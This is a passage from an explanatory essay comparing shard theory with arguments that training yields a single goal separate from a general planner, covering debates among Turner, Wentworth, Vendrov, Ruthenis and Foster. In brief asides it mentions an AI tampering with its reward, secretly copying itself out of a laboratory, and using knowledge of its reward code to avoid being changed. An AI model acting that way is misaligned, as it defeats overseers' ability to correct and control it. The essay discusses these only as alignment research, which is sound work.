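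The shards in this account share both a world model and a planner. Chan read it the same way, and noted that by default the shards do no search of their own and only carry out learned strategies for influencing the planner. One reader compared the theory to the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in which different regions bid for behaviors such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and a central structure lets the strongest bid through. But each of those regions also carries out its own behavior, whereas the juice shard doesn't need its own method for opening a cupboard, since the baby can use the same planning ability to get juice, toys or attention.

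If Pope and Turner are right, this is how people develop a reusable planner without a single goal that all their planning serves. It is less clear whether their goals are stored separately from the planner. Shards and the planner are distinct parts of the theory, which suggests that they are. But a shard also contains learned habits for steering this particular planner, and those might not work with another one. Chan observed that the theory doesn't specify how the planner works, what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. Without those details, nobody can say how much would have to change for the baby to stop wanting juice.

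The human evidence is also disputed. One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems odd if people learn all their values. Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, even though evolution can't have written mathematics into the genome. Genes could affect how quickly a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. Lang tentatively agreed that people learn most of their values, but suspected that the brain contains evolved "hacks" that developers would struggle to reproduce. If so, even a correct theory of how babies come to want juice might not apply to neural networks.

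### Two claims that come apart

Shard theory claims that the goal an agent learns need not be reward, and that an agent need not have a single goal. These two claims are easy to confuse. Training with the trash can and the button might produce any of these four robots.

| Robot | Does it aim at reward? | Does it have one goal? | Is its goal separate from its planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans how to get the button pressed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
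| Plans how to get trash into cans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for clean floors, charged batteries and company, with weights that depend on the situation | No | No | Yes |
| Has a learned response to trash in each kind of room | No | No | It has no planner |

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* and the 2019 compression argument are compatible on this point, because the robot that plans how to get trash into cans could fit both. It ignores the button and cares only about a correlate of its past rewards, which is consistent with everything in Turner's essay. It is also a general planner with a compact goal, which is what the compression argument predicts.

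Having several goals doesn't rule out factoring either. The robot that wants clean floors, charged batteries and company could keep those goals in a list, with a rule for when each one matters, and pass the result to its planner. Abel and Ho's rat, which must combine its goals to collect three pieces of cheese, shows why this might be useful. Someone could then redirect the robot by editing the list. To show that a policy isn't factored, shard theorists need a further argument that its goals are entangled with the way it plans, as with Carlsmith's animal advocate, whose compassion interferes with the work. Neither the update rule nor the juice example provides that argument.

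### A planner that consults learned values

Byrnes describes a model-based learner with a built-in planner. A fixed reward function responds to what actually happens. A separate, learned value function rates each plan before the system acts on it. After the system carries out the plan, the reward corrects the value function.

In Byrnes's account, people work roughly this way. When a person thinks of going to the candy store, the thought of eating candy comes with it. That thought has often come just before reward, so the value function assigns a high value to the idea of going, and the person goes. The person is drawn to candy and may never think about reward.

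Addictive drugs show how far the reward function and the value function can differ. Many people who have never tried such a drug avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would trigger a strong reward, but only after they took it. They decide beforehand using their value function, which assigns the plan a low value. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they change their own reward to match what they value.

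Byrnes agrees with Turner that reward need not be what an agent wants, and his account includes a planner from the start. In such a system, planning and evaluation don't have to become separate through compression pressure, because the designers have already separated them. The value function is something like a goal slot, but it may contain a patchwork of attractions and aversions learned from many different rewards. Replacing the value function would lead the same planner to choose different plans, though it might still tend to generate first the kinds of plan that used to rate well.

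Byrnes is much less optimistic about what happens as such an agent keeps learning. Every correction brings the value function closer to the reward function, including the reward function's mistakes. If the agent once tries tampering with its reward and gets a large payoff, it will want to do so again. Correcting the agent afterward is also too late for some plans, such as secretly copying itself out of a laboratory.

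The restriction Turner added in September 2023 excludes this kind of system. It limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, which update a policy without using a separate world model. But people had already read the title as a claim about reinforcement learning in general. The writer Gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) then asked for proofs or experiments to settle how widely the title's claim applies.

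The restriction is less informative than it sounds, because "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not what the network learns. A network trained this way may still develop a world model and a planner, so no one can determine which of the four robots they have by reading the training code. One participant in that debate argued that a model-free algorithm may learn something that optimizes reward, and a model-based one may learn something that doesn't.

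Lang at first thought programs such as MuZero might be an exception to shard theory, because they choose actions by predicted value. MuZero is a game-playing system from DeepMind that learns a world model and searches with it. A commenter on Lang's essay replied that using an evaluation is different from aiming at it. A chess program can use a learned score to compare moves even if everything it represents is about pieces and threats. Turner claimed that agents don't usually come to care about the score itself, and Lang accepted a similar correction from Byrnes.

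### What counts as a shard

Chan's main complaint was that nobody had precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a network. Chan could not identify any by introspection either. Chan also borrowed a comparison from Rohin Shah, another safety researcher: treating reward as the agent's target is like Newtonian mechanics, and treating it as a tool that shapes the agent is like general relativity. The second view is more accurate, but the first is a decent approximation in most situations.

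Lang found that many of the theory's claims, including those about reward, don't involve shards. The theory's core definition of a shard is a set of context-dependent computations that helped bring about reward in the past. Lang agreed that reinforcement learning produces such things but could derive few testable predictions from the definition. Suppose an agent scratches the wall just before it finds food. Training may strengthen the scratching, but it isn't part of any shard because it never helped the agent find food. An agent then contains both shards and other things, which is true of almost any agent. Lang reports that Turner also thought it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a "theory".

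This definition of a shard is too loose to settle whether goals can be separated from planning. A planner with one fixed goal, active in every situation because it helped in every situation, would count as a single very large shard. To differ from its rival, shard theory needs the stronger claim that there are many influences, mostly inactive and largely independent of one another. Researchers can test that claim only by examining the inside of a network.

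Turner has since become less attached to predicting which shards will form. In a later comment on the 2022 essay, Turner expected the most important systems to be language models with tools and supporting software, and no longer expected the networks themselves to be agents with their own goals.

Lang could easily see how policy gradients would build up many habits, but found it much harder to see how they would build a planner. It wasn't clear why, when an action is rewarded, the update would improve a search procedure instead of adding one more habit, or what would determine the few outcomes the search ends up serving. Lang thought that a planner might well get more reward than the habits, and that once an agent could plan competently it might unlearn any habits that had become useless. But a policy's higher reward doesn't explain how training would produce that policy.

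## Is search with a goal the cheaper solution?

A planner might replace habits because it takes up less of the network. If so, compactness would help explain how training produces a planner, since higher reward alone does not explain this. John Wentworth made this argument to Turner in August 2022, and the discussion that followed changed some participants' minds.

### The agent that makes someone smile

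Turner asked what would go wrong with a simple training scheme. A person watches a robot through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the robot makes them smile. Training continues on increasingly hard tasks until the robot is generally intelligent. Turner predicted a "spread of situationally-activated computations" that push the robot toward things that used to come with reward. For example, the robot might tell a joke whenever it is near a person. Turner thought it improbable that the robot would seize the button and press it forever, and didn't expect it to care only about smiles either.

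Wentworth answered that such a spread could probably be ruled out, because it encodes a policy much less compactly than explicit search plus one or more simple objectives. Wentworth didn't claim to know what the objectives would be. They could be button presses, smiles, or anything else compact that correlated almost perfectly with reward during training. Wentworth roughly estimated that human values come from some tens of simple sources, and that a trained network would probably have fewer.

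The argument assumes that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer weights, because more weights are then free to vary and more of the network's possible settings implement that policy. It also assumes that training on varied tasks requires general ability, and that compactness then favors a few general parts over many specialized ones. Both assumptions extend the 2019 compression argument.

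A few days later, *What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) added the premise that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and the same route finder can do that if it accepts Sacramento as a destination. An agent with one permanent goal would therefore still benefit from a planner that accepts many different goals. In the maze calculation, the planner was the shorter program only if the destinations or the mazes varied. A single task can supply that variety if it contains many smaller tasks with different destinations.

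Turner replied that, outside tiny mazes, an agent that always searched with one fixed objective would keep running out of time. It could save computation by storing results for reuse, and those stored results would be shards. He added that people, the only available example of general intelligence, don't search in every situation to serve a simple objective. He also suspected, with low confidence, that early habits might leave too little training signal for search to develop.

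Wentworth then dropped the word "search" and said the important part was a subroutine that takes in a goal and works out how to achieve it. It could store common solutions and use heuristics suited to its surroundings. Wentworth guessed that a network would have basically one such subroutine. Turner replied that this was roughly what "contextually activated computations" had meant, with some differences about when the subroutine would be neutral between goals. By this point both expected something like a planner, but they still disagreed about how many things would direct it and whether those things would depend on the situation.

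Ivan Vendrov, another participant, at first agreed with Wentworth but expected search with simple objectives only after training on a massive number of tasks. He thought that if developers trained the robot on smiles alone, generality would bring no benefit and Turner's prediction would be more likely. Thane Ruthenis later gave another reason why variety would favor generality, in a comment on Wentworth's essay. Agents in the real world often face new situations, which they can't have memorized, and if failure is fatal this puts direct pressure on them to be general.

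Another commenter accepted that search compresses many plans into one procedure for generating plans, but pointed out that objectives can be compressed in the same way. A network could store a compact rule that produces an objective for each situation. Suppose a robot has to reach a different cell in each of 100 mazes. A list of destinations takes 700 bits, at 7 bits each. A rule such as "go to the cell with the red door" might take 50 bits, and it produces a different destination in every maze. The commenter's opponent in the thread wanted to call the rule itself the goal, just as winning is a person's goal both when they aim for checkmate in chess and when they try to score in football.

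A compact solution can have a goal that depends on context. But this is a weak objection to separating goals from planning ability, because a robot that works out its destination from a rule and then passes it to a planner still stores the source of its goals separately from the planner. Someone could redirect the robot by replacing the rule.

### Whether training can get there

Even if the planner is the most compact solution, training still has to reach it from its starting point. One commenter suggested that old heuristics have "friction". An agent uses a heuristic with a good record more often, so that heuristic gets reinforced more often, and a slightly better new one may never replace it. The agent could then get permanently stuck with a solution that captures, say, 90% of the possible reward.

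The update rule from Turner's earlier essay gives a different result. Suppose an agent uses an old heuristic 95% of the time and earns a reward of 1 from it, and uses a new one 5% of the time and earns 1.1. The rule multiplies each reward by the probability that the policy would have done something else, so it changes the weights more after a rare choice than after a common one. Over 100 tries, the old heuristic receives 95 × 1 × 0.05 = 4.75 units of reinforcement, and the new one receives 5 × 1.1 × 0.95 = 5.225. On average, the new heuristic becomes more likely to be used, and with a step size of 0.1 it catches up after about 2,500 tries. If the agent had started by using the old heuristic 99% of the time, this would take about 10,800 tries.

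So a worse heuristic's head start delays a better one but doesn't stop it from taking over, provided that the better heuristic already exists and the agent sometimes uses it. A planner may not meet that condition, since a partly built planner may be useless. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives this as one reason the order of learning might matter, since training has difficulty building long chains of processing whose steps aren't useful on their own. Features that form early can also remove the training signal that later ones would need. If habits already earn nearly all the reward, a planner can add little.

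The same essay gives reasons to think the path might not matter. Some networks first memorize their training examples and then, much later, abruptly switch to a general method, which is called grokking. Changes like this could wipe out the early habits. Many routes may also connect solutions that look very different, without performance getting much worse along the way. The essay stays mostly agnostic about whether the path matters.

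### How much room a policy takes up

A network whose weights are a string of bits illustrates the volume premise. Each bit that a policy doesn't need can be 0 or 1, which doubles the number of settings that implement the policy. In the ten-by-ten maze, the planner took 1,180 bits and the tables for six destinations took 1,200, so 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many settings would implement the planner as the tables. With a single destination, the table is 980 bits shorter than the planner, so 2⁹⁸⁰ times as many settings would implement the table.

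This compares one planner with one set of tables. If the same network could also hold two million different bundles of habits, each 1,200 bits long and as good as the tables, together they would fill about twice as many of its possible settings as the planner. One participant in the thread thought real networks were like this, and that the broad regions favored by training contain diverse bundles of heuristics that perform about equally well. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later raised a related objection to arguments that count possible goals.

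Vendrov raised a similar problem in an exchange with Vladimir Nesov, who was defending the volume premise. In his example, the whole model is a matrix, a square grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Some matrices are degenerate, meaning that they send different inputs to the same output. Each of these simpler behaviors takes up more room than any single non-degenerate behavior, but a matrix chosen at random is almost certain not to be degenerate.

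An even smaller model shows where the extra room comes from. It multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, each between −1 and 1. Within a tolerance of 0.01, 5.6% of the possible settings multiply the input by zero, 0.7% multiply it by one half, and about 94% do neither. Zero is easier to reach because when *a* is almost zero, *b* can be nearly anything, whereas for one half, any given *a* allows at most a narrow range of *b*. The settings for zero therefore take up about eight times the volume of those for one half, even though "multiply by zero" and "multiply by a half" are about equally short as programs.

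Vendrov also thought that if most weights were free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but said that in practice they could shrink such models only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the free directions may not line up with individual weights. In the two-weight network, doubling *a* and halving *b* is a free direction because it leaves the function unchanged, but setting either weight to zero destroys the function. A network can therefore have many free directions even when few of its weights can be removed.

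Nesov's version of the premise also gives no reason to expect a planner rather than an enormous table that makes the same moves in every situation. Nesov groups the possible networks by what they do, and expects behaviors with short descriptions to take up more volume. But the planner and the table have the same behavior, so they have the same shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that an outside observer can't tell from a complete policy which planner and goal produced it. To derive a planner from the volume premise, one has to compare the weights that each mechanism uses, as Wentworth does.

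Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, gives the idea of "room" an exact meaning. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that many of the main theorems in statistics assume that different parameters always give different models, and that even a tiny change in the parameters changes the model. The two-weight network breaks both assumptions. For such models, the share of settings whose error is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly as

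V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

as ε gets smaller, where λ is the "learning coefficient". If all *d* weights matter independently, λ is *d*/2. Free directions make it smaller, so the solution takes up more room. With ε at 0.01, a solution with λ = 5 fills about ten billion times as much room as one with λ = 10, if they are alike in other respects.

The definition doesn't settle whether a planner has a smaller λ than a bundle of habits. Murfet raised a similar question in a comment on Wentworth's essay, asking whether there is a general principle of Bayesian statistics by which general-purpose search comes to dominate when the data are sequences of varying length. Wentworth's argument needs such a principle, but so far it has only the intuition that a short program ought to use few weights.

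### Small weights and short programs

Vendrov has a different explanation of why large networks generalize. Developers often train with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squares of the weights. This favors policies with a low norm (the square root of that sum), which Vendrov argued isn't the same as a short description. Vendrov cited a network studied by the researcher Neel Nanda, in which weight decay slowly favored a general algorithm over memorized answers. But a general algorithm with a low norm doesn't have to be a search.

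The difference matters for shard theory, as the earlier maze with cheese in the corner shows. The cheese and the corner always appear together. Suppose their weights on going forward must add up to 1. A policy that uses only the cheese has weights of 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1. A policy that uses both equally has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares sum to 0.5. Weight decay therefore favors keeping both cues, whereas a programmer who wanted a short program would drop one.

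Depth complicates this because, in a deeper network, a cue reaches the output through a chain of weights that multiply together. The table gives the lowest possible sum of squared weights for a total influence of 1, with either one cue or 100 cues that always appear together.

| Weights in the chain | One cue | 100 cues, each with its own chain | 100 cues feeding one shared chain |
|---|---|---|---|
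| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 13.9 | 0.65 |

In a chain of three weights, 100 separate pathways incur a much larger weight penalty than one. The penalty is smallest when the 100 cues remain but share a pathway. The calculation leaves out everything nonlinear about real networks, so it can't show that they will develop a shared planner. It does suggest that pressure for small weights could favor shared machinery while many cues still drive it. That is closer to Pope and Turner's shards bidding on plans than to a single simple objective.

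Bushnaq thought that low norm and short description might turn out to be "equivalent-ish". By Bushnaq's calculation, the region around a good solution is broader when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. A penalty on passing information between parts of the network should reduce the number of features, and as Bushnaq recalled, the group's experiments had found broader regions when connections were penalized. Bushnaq wasn't sure that the resulting measure was exactly description length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence would change their mind.

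Later experiments have not settled which measure to use. The urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues fit a preference for short descriptions, but the graph experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues are evidence against such a preference. Description length seems to predict some of the results of training, but not reliably enough to rule out a whole class of policies.

### A fixed budget of steps

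About two days after conceding most of Wentworth's point in the thread, Vendrov had changed sides. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) argues that training doesn't select for the shortest program. Human programmers do, more or less, because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Taken to the extreme, this preference leads to bogosort, a very short program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Sorting ten items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

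Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time the developers have already chosen. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that perform best within those limits. It doesn't reward a policy for being shorter, and any computation used for search could have been used to run a better policy.

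In the maze calculation, the planner needs fewer bits than the table of moves, but the table needs fewer steps. The table takes one lookup to choose a move, while a planner may have to visit all 100 cells first. On a trip of 40 moves, the table takes 40 lookups, while a planner that searches again before every move could make up to 4,000 visits. A planner that stores its route needs at most 100 visits and 40 lookups, but it also needs memory for the route.

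A network that does 100 million operations per step can easily make a hundred visits. The number of sequential steps is a tighter limit. A network could search outward from the destination in all directions at once, one cell further in each round, so a route of 40 moves would take 40 rounds. That fits into 50 steps if each round takes only one step. In a maze that is a single winding corridor, the longest route has 99 moves and doesn't fit, although a network that searched from both ends at once would need only 50 rounds.

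*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, adds a complication for transformers. Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, and each layer has its own weights, so if a search uses the same subroutine in many rounds, training has to produce a separate copy for each round. If 200 of the 1,000 bits in the search program for the maze describe one round of spreading out, those 200 bits have to be learned again for every round.

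| How the planner repeats a round | Planner and map | Destinations at which it becomes shorter than tables |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, used in a loop | 1,180 bits | 6 |
| 40 separate copies | 8,980 bits | 45 |
| 99 separate copies | 20,780 bits | None: tables for all 100 take 20,000 |

A compressed file of the finished network could store the round once and note that it repeats, but training has to get the weights right in every copy of the round. The volume premise also counts the weights in every copy. So in a network without loops, the short program that Wentworth has in mind may use a lot of weights.

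The limit on steps applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning sends each new word back through the same weights, so it can loop and store intermediate results. Turner's imaginary robot also had a memory that carried over from one moment to the next, as Turner acknowledged in the thread. The argument about steps is therefore much stronger against a search inside one pass than against a planner that works over many passes.

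Vendrov makes several exceptions. In randomized mazes and other environments with few regularities, habits may offer no shortcut, so search takes little or no extra computation. A preference for simplicity could then favor search. Future training methods might also have a bottleneck like the genome's, for instance if many distant computers had to train one network together over slow connections.

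Control is the most important exception here. Vendrov counts something as search only if it evaluates several candidates and returns the best. A thermostat doesn't search in this sense, because it only subtracts the actual temperature from the desired one and turns the heating on or off. Vendrov thinks training might well select for this kind of control, including controllers that set targets for other controllers, and for internal representations of desired outcomes. But turning a thermostat's dial makes the same mechanism maintain a different temperature, so a controller can have a goal slot without any inner search. Even if Vendrov is right about search, a network could still store its goal separately.

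### Planning without listing plans

*What's General-Purpose Search* is partly an answer to Vendrov. Wentworth had noticed that skeptics of the argument pictured a system that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People seldom plan like that. Someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar first looks for a free hour, because time is the tight constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so an hour at the end of the day is best. The shopper has ruled out most possible plans without considering any of them in detail.

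Breaking a problem into parts greatly reduces the work of planning. Ten choices with ten options each make ten billion possible plans, but if the choices don't affect each other, the planner can settle them one at a time and compare only 100 options. Real choices do affect each other, and Leon Lang asked in the comments whether solving each small problem would still involve trying out options. Wentworth agreed that it might, but said this is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small.

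Efficient planning also needs heuristics, which seem to tie the planner to particular tasks. One of Wentworth's two answers is that a planner can generate heuristics by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance from each cell to the destination, and try the closest cells first. On a ten-by-ten grid with no walls, this takes it from one corner to the opposite one through 19 cells, whereas a search spreading out equally in all directions would visit all 100. In a winding maze, the saving may disappear.

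Wentworth also answers that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with planning a road trip to almost any city, but not with moderating an online debate. "Find a free hour first" helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday, but doesn't help someone with nothing to do. Wentworth attributes this to stable constraints in the environment, such as physical laws, money and time, which limit most goals in the same way. If so, a planner could have a great many learned heuristics and still be retargetable.

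Stockfish is a harder case for this claim, because its methods of evaluating positions would be of little use for a new goal, even with the same board and rules. The heuristics seem to carry over only between goals of a similar type, such as reaching one city or another, as Lang notes in a summary of Wentworth's essay. If so, how easily someone can retarget a planner would depend on how different the new goal is, and an edit that sends a robot to another room would reveal little about whether someone could give it an entirely different purpose.

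The essay moved Vendrov "substantially" toward expecting planners that use heuristics in this way, despite the computation they need. Vendrov thought the recursion premise applied only to networks with loops, and still rejected the claim that training favors short descriptions.

Part of the remaining dispute was about what "search" means. Wentworth counts anything as general-purpose search if it takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Vendrov objected that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves sets of equations directly, without trying candidates. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, also wanted to reserve the word for procedures that propose options and weigh them. Turner suggested "general-purpose planning", which describes Wentworth's definition better. Wentworth's argument requires only a planner, meaning something that finds a way to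 a given end. A system can have one without much inner search, and Vendrov's objection is mostly to inner search.

They also disagreed about how much a system can do without search. A commenter told Vendrov that search seems central to what humans can do. Vendrov credited human success to language and imitation instead, because they let people accumulate knowledge. Vendrov also cited AlphaStar, which plays extremely well and very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts, whereas AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions. The commenter replied that culture and search could both matter. AlphaZero's network complicates both positions, because it may do no search itself but learned to play by imitating the results of one.

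### The price of a replaceable goal

In a fully factored agent, a developer could replace the world model, the planner or the reward function without changing the other two. In March 2023, the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that this flexibility takes a lot of compute, and that many systems are deliberately designed without it. They use an amortized policy, which stores the results of past optimization and uses them to choose actions directly. Such a policy takes little compute to run, but one learned for a certain reward function may be very bad for another.

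A factored agent also has to store information that its current goal doesn't require, in case a different goal does. Suppose a robot in the ten-by-ten maze only walks one route of 20 moves. Storing the moves takes 40 bits. Storing the map takes 180 bits, most of which describe walls the robot will never come near, and the planner takes additional bits. If the robot has learned only from reward, it may never have recorded those walls. Editing its goal would then fail even if the goal were stored in one place, because the robot would lack the information to plan a route anywhere else.

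Millidge concludes that fully separating goals from planning is one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, not the natural default. People and deep learning systems fall somewhere in between. Where a given system falls depends on its constraints and on how quickly efficiency drops as generality increases.

Wentworth's recursion premise suggests that generality may take fewer extra resources than it seems, because information that is useless for the final goal may be useful for a subgoal. A robot that has to fetch keys, avoid people and recharge on its way to one room will need to know about most of the building. Millidge's point is strongest for a system that does one job in one way, and it becomes weaker as the job gets longer and more varied. Developers train general-purpose models on a very wide range of jobs, so generality is more useful to these models than to the game-playing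 agents that Millidge's examples resemble. But they don't need complete generality, and a model's planner may work for any goal people commonly ask about but work badly for the rest.

### Where each objection lands

Wentworth's conclusion needs all of its premises, but the objections hit different ones.

| Objection | Premise it hits | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Many bundles of habits may together outnumber the planners | A compact policy is the one training will probably find | Each compact policy may still be likelier than each bundle |
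| Weight decay favors small weights | Training prefers short descriptions | Pressure to share machinery |
| Search uses up a fixed budget of steps | A shorter policy is a better one | Controllers, planners that list few options, and systems that run in loops |
| Training may not be able to build a planner gradually | The best solution is within reach | A planner that becomes useful in small stages |
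| A compact rule can produce different goals in different situations | Compact objectives are fixed and few | A planner that serves whatever goal the rule produces |
| Separation means keeping information that the current goal doesn't need | Varied tasks demand full generality | A planner for a limited range of goals |

The objection about context-dependent goals comes closest to what Turner predicted for the smiling robot, and it is also the easiest to reconcile with a separate planner. The objections about steps and about the path of training do count against a separate planner, but they depend on the network's architecture and on what it has already learned. Wentworth was too quick to rule out a set of influences that are each tied to a context, because nobody has shown that training favors the kind of simplicity that a planner has.

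## Do context-bound influences only delay a single goal?

Context-bound influences could form early in training and later give way to a single goal. In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022), Thane Ruthenis accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development but expects further training to move the agent toward a wrapper-mind, whose whole cognition serves one fixed goal held in its outermost decision loop. If so, shard theory correctly describes weak agents, but the agents that safety researchers worry about most would have a single goal.

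Ruthenis doesn't predict a clean wrapper-mind. The process depends on the details of training, and it might end somewhere surprising or stop halfway, as Ruthenis thinks it may in humans. The delay thesis is therefore about the direction in which training moves an agent. This makes it hard to refute by looking inside a network, since a network full of shards might be at an early stage. But because the process can stop halfway, there is also no guarantee that any real system will end up with a single goal.

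There are three separate reasons to expect context-bound influences to give way to a single goal. Varied training might eliminate every goal narrower than the one it rewards. A capable agent might need a mechanism that invents new ways of acting, and this mechanism might come to control the rest of the agent. Or the agent might notice that its goals conflict and unify them itself, possibly even after training has ended.

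### Values that stay open to revision

*wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) argues against treating a fixed goal as the normal form of an intelligent agent. People come to love things they once knew nothing about, and lose their faith and sometimes regain it. In this view, values have to be as open to revision as beliefs, because caring about a thing means caring about part of one's model of the world, and that model can change. A wrapper-mind revises its beliefs but never its goal, which the essay says makes it much more dangerous than an agent that has moral doubts and listens to arguments.

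Turner agreed, and added an example in the comments. A parent may say they love their child unconditionally, but if a machine turned the child's brain into Napoleon's, the parent might find that they didn't love the result. Turner would say that the parent had learned in which contexts their value is active, not that the value had changed.

However, a changeable goal need not resemble a human one. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then switches to staples. A fixed goal can also leave details to be learned. A third commenter described a paperclip maximizer that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It would discover that people use paperclips to hold paper together, and might make bigger ones if people began clipping thicker stacks. Its behavior would keep changing while its outermost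 goal stayed the same, so an agent whose behavior changes may still be a wrapper-mind.

### Training that no narrower goal survives

Ruthenis starts from the fact that training corrects an agent less and less as the agent improves. Explicitly pursuing the reward function, *R*, is often a poor way to score well, because habits are faster, and a calculator can do its job without any goal. In more complex environments, a collection of shards can approximate *R* quite closely. But if training moves the agent between many very different environments, including some it has never seen, whatever the shards jointly aim at will differ from *R* in at least one of them. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that represents and pursues *R* would do well everywhere.

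The argument needs another step to show that *R* would be the agent's only goal. Training sometimes puts the agent in situations where it has barely enough resources to succeed. If it uses any of them on another goal, it fails, and training weakens that goal in proportion to how much it distracts the agent.

Suppose a robot has enough battery for 100 steps, and its tasks take anywhere from 1 to 100 steps, with each length equally common. If it watches birds for five steps before starting work, it fails every task that takes more than 95 steps. That is 5% of tasks, so training discourages the birdwatching. But if the robot watches birds only after finishing its task, it loses no reward, so training doesn't select against the habit. Scarcity therefore eliminates goals that interfere with the task, but it can leave others in place if they are active only in contexts where they don't interfere,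 as shard theory predicts.

In a long exchange with Ruthenis in the comments, Charles Foster objected that the essay conflates how an agent makes decisions with what it aims at. Like Turner, Foster pointed out that selection for reward can't single out an agent that wants *R* itself. Even if selection favored behavior that serves *R*, this wouldn't show that one fixed goal produced the behavior.

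Foster also suspected that the argument was a tautology. If training produced a highly competent agent with some other goal, a defender could always answer that the environments weren't diverse enough or that the selection was too weak. The argument would then claim only that selecting hard enough for an agent that pursues *R* produces one, where "hard enough" means whatever amount produces it. Ruthenis answered that every new training scenario adds information about *R* to the agent, and that an ideal process with full diversity and no remaining errors would identify *R* uniquely. Foster replied that the information might go into the agent's world model and not its goals. An agent could know the exact code of *R* and use this knowledge only to avoid further changes to itself.

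An agent can also stop needing correction for reasons unrelated to pursuing *R*. In the video game CoastRunners, a boat can score points in a lagoon without finishing the race. Foster described how the boat circles there by accident and gets a reward, training strengthens the circling, and the boat then rarely reaches the finish, where it could have learned something better. In another of Foster's examples, developers take a version of MuZero that has learned to protect its king in chess and reward it only for marching the king unprotected toward enemy pawns. It keeps avoiding the positions that lead there. If reaching the reward took five moves, each of which the program makes 1% of the time, the program would reach it once in ten billion attempts. MuZero's ability to plan ahead doesn't help it discover a reward it has never received.

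Another commenter pointed out that a collection of shards that does the right thing in every training scenario needs no correction either. Ruthenis replied that such a collection would either behave exactly like an agent that optimizes *R* or do worse, in which case training would keep improving it. This is a fair argument about behavior, but it doesn't show that the shards have disappeared, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that very different planners and goals can produce identical behavior in every situation.

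Ruthenis replaced *R* with *G*, the natural goal that best describes what the rewards have in common, such as winning the race. This avoids predicting an agent that wants reward for its own sake. Foster doubted that a reward function implies any such goal by itself. Ruthenis had compared training to a chisel shaped around the goal, and Foster answered that a chisel doesn't need the shape of the statue. Teaching a dog to sit relies heavily on the dog's existing habits and its liking for treats. What a learner picks up from rewards therefore depends on what it already does.

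### A mechanism that invents new habits

Ruthenis then gave another argument that doesn't assume perfect training. Suppose an environment is so varied that the habits it requires won't fit in the agent's memory. The agent then has to work out new heuristics as it goes, using what Ruthenis calls a heuristics generator. The generator would have to take priority over the individual habits so that it could suppress or rewrite any that had stopped working. Training would improve the generator only when the heuristics it produced earned reward, so it would come to serve *G* or something close to *G*.

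Foster agreed that a capable agent needs a mechanism for generating heuristics but saw no reason for this generator to control the agent. The shards could call it as a subroutine, store the heuristics it produced, and otherwise work as before. One such heuristic might be to call the generator in unfamiliar surroundings. The generator would also have to accept many different subgoals. Once an agent has worked out that it needs a fast boat, it should think about boats, and constant reminders about winning would only distract it. People can plan for nearly any end, even though evolution selected that ability for spreading genes.

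Wentworth's point about subgoals supports Foster here, because a planner that can serve any subgoal can also serve any shard. The need for new heuristics is a good reason to expect a reusable planner, but a much weaker reason to expect a single goal.

Ruthenis argued that the generator's improvement depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose the agent uses it in one race to find better ways to win and in another to find better ways to drive in circles. Only the first use raises the reward, so training strengthens both the generator and the habit of using it to win races. After many races, the agent has a very general mechanism that it uses only for winning them.

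An agent that happened to like graceful circles wouldn't get any better at them. It gets the same reward whether it wins after a graceful circle or a clumsy one, so training strengthens both equally. Shorter circles waste less time, so training would favor them until the agent stopped making circles altogether. Ruthenis concluded that an agent's abilities can grow only in the service of *G*, at least until the agent is sophisticated enough to manipulate its own training.

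Foster thought this picture left out most of learning. Many methods correct an agent's predictions from one moment to the next, without waiting for a reward. A baby who reaches for a bottle and misses can see where the hand went and adjust. An agent with memory could practice its circles within one episode, and if it then won, training would strengthen the later, better circles more than the earlier ones. Ruthenis answered that learning within an episode is an advanced ability, and that racing would improve both within and between episodes. Ruthenis also called this a crux, and would have to move toward shard theory if agents can easily learn early on to improve by their own standards.

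They also discussed an agent that can win games it has never seen. On Ruthenis's account, it studies the rules, derives an aim for that game, and then plans. If it reliably derives the right aim, it must contain some representation of winning that doesn't depend on the game. Foster thought the part that derives aims looked like a bunch of shards. The agent sees red players and blue players with guns, recalls similar games, and tries shooting at the other team. In a shooting game that players win by standing still for 30 seconds, an agent with a general goal of winning would also have to discover this by trial and error.

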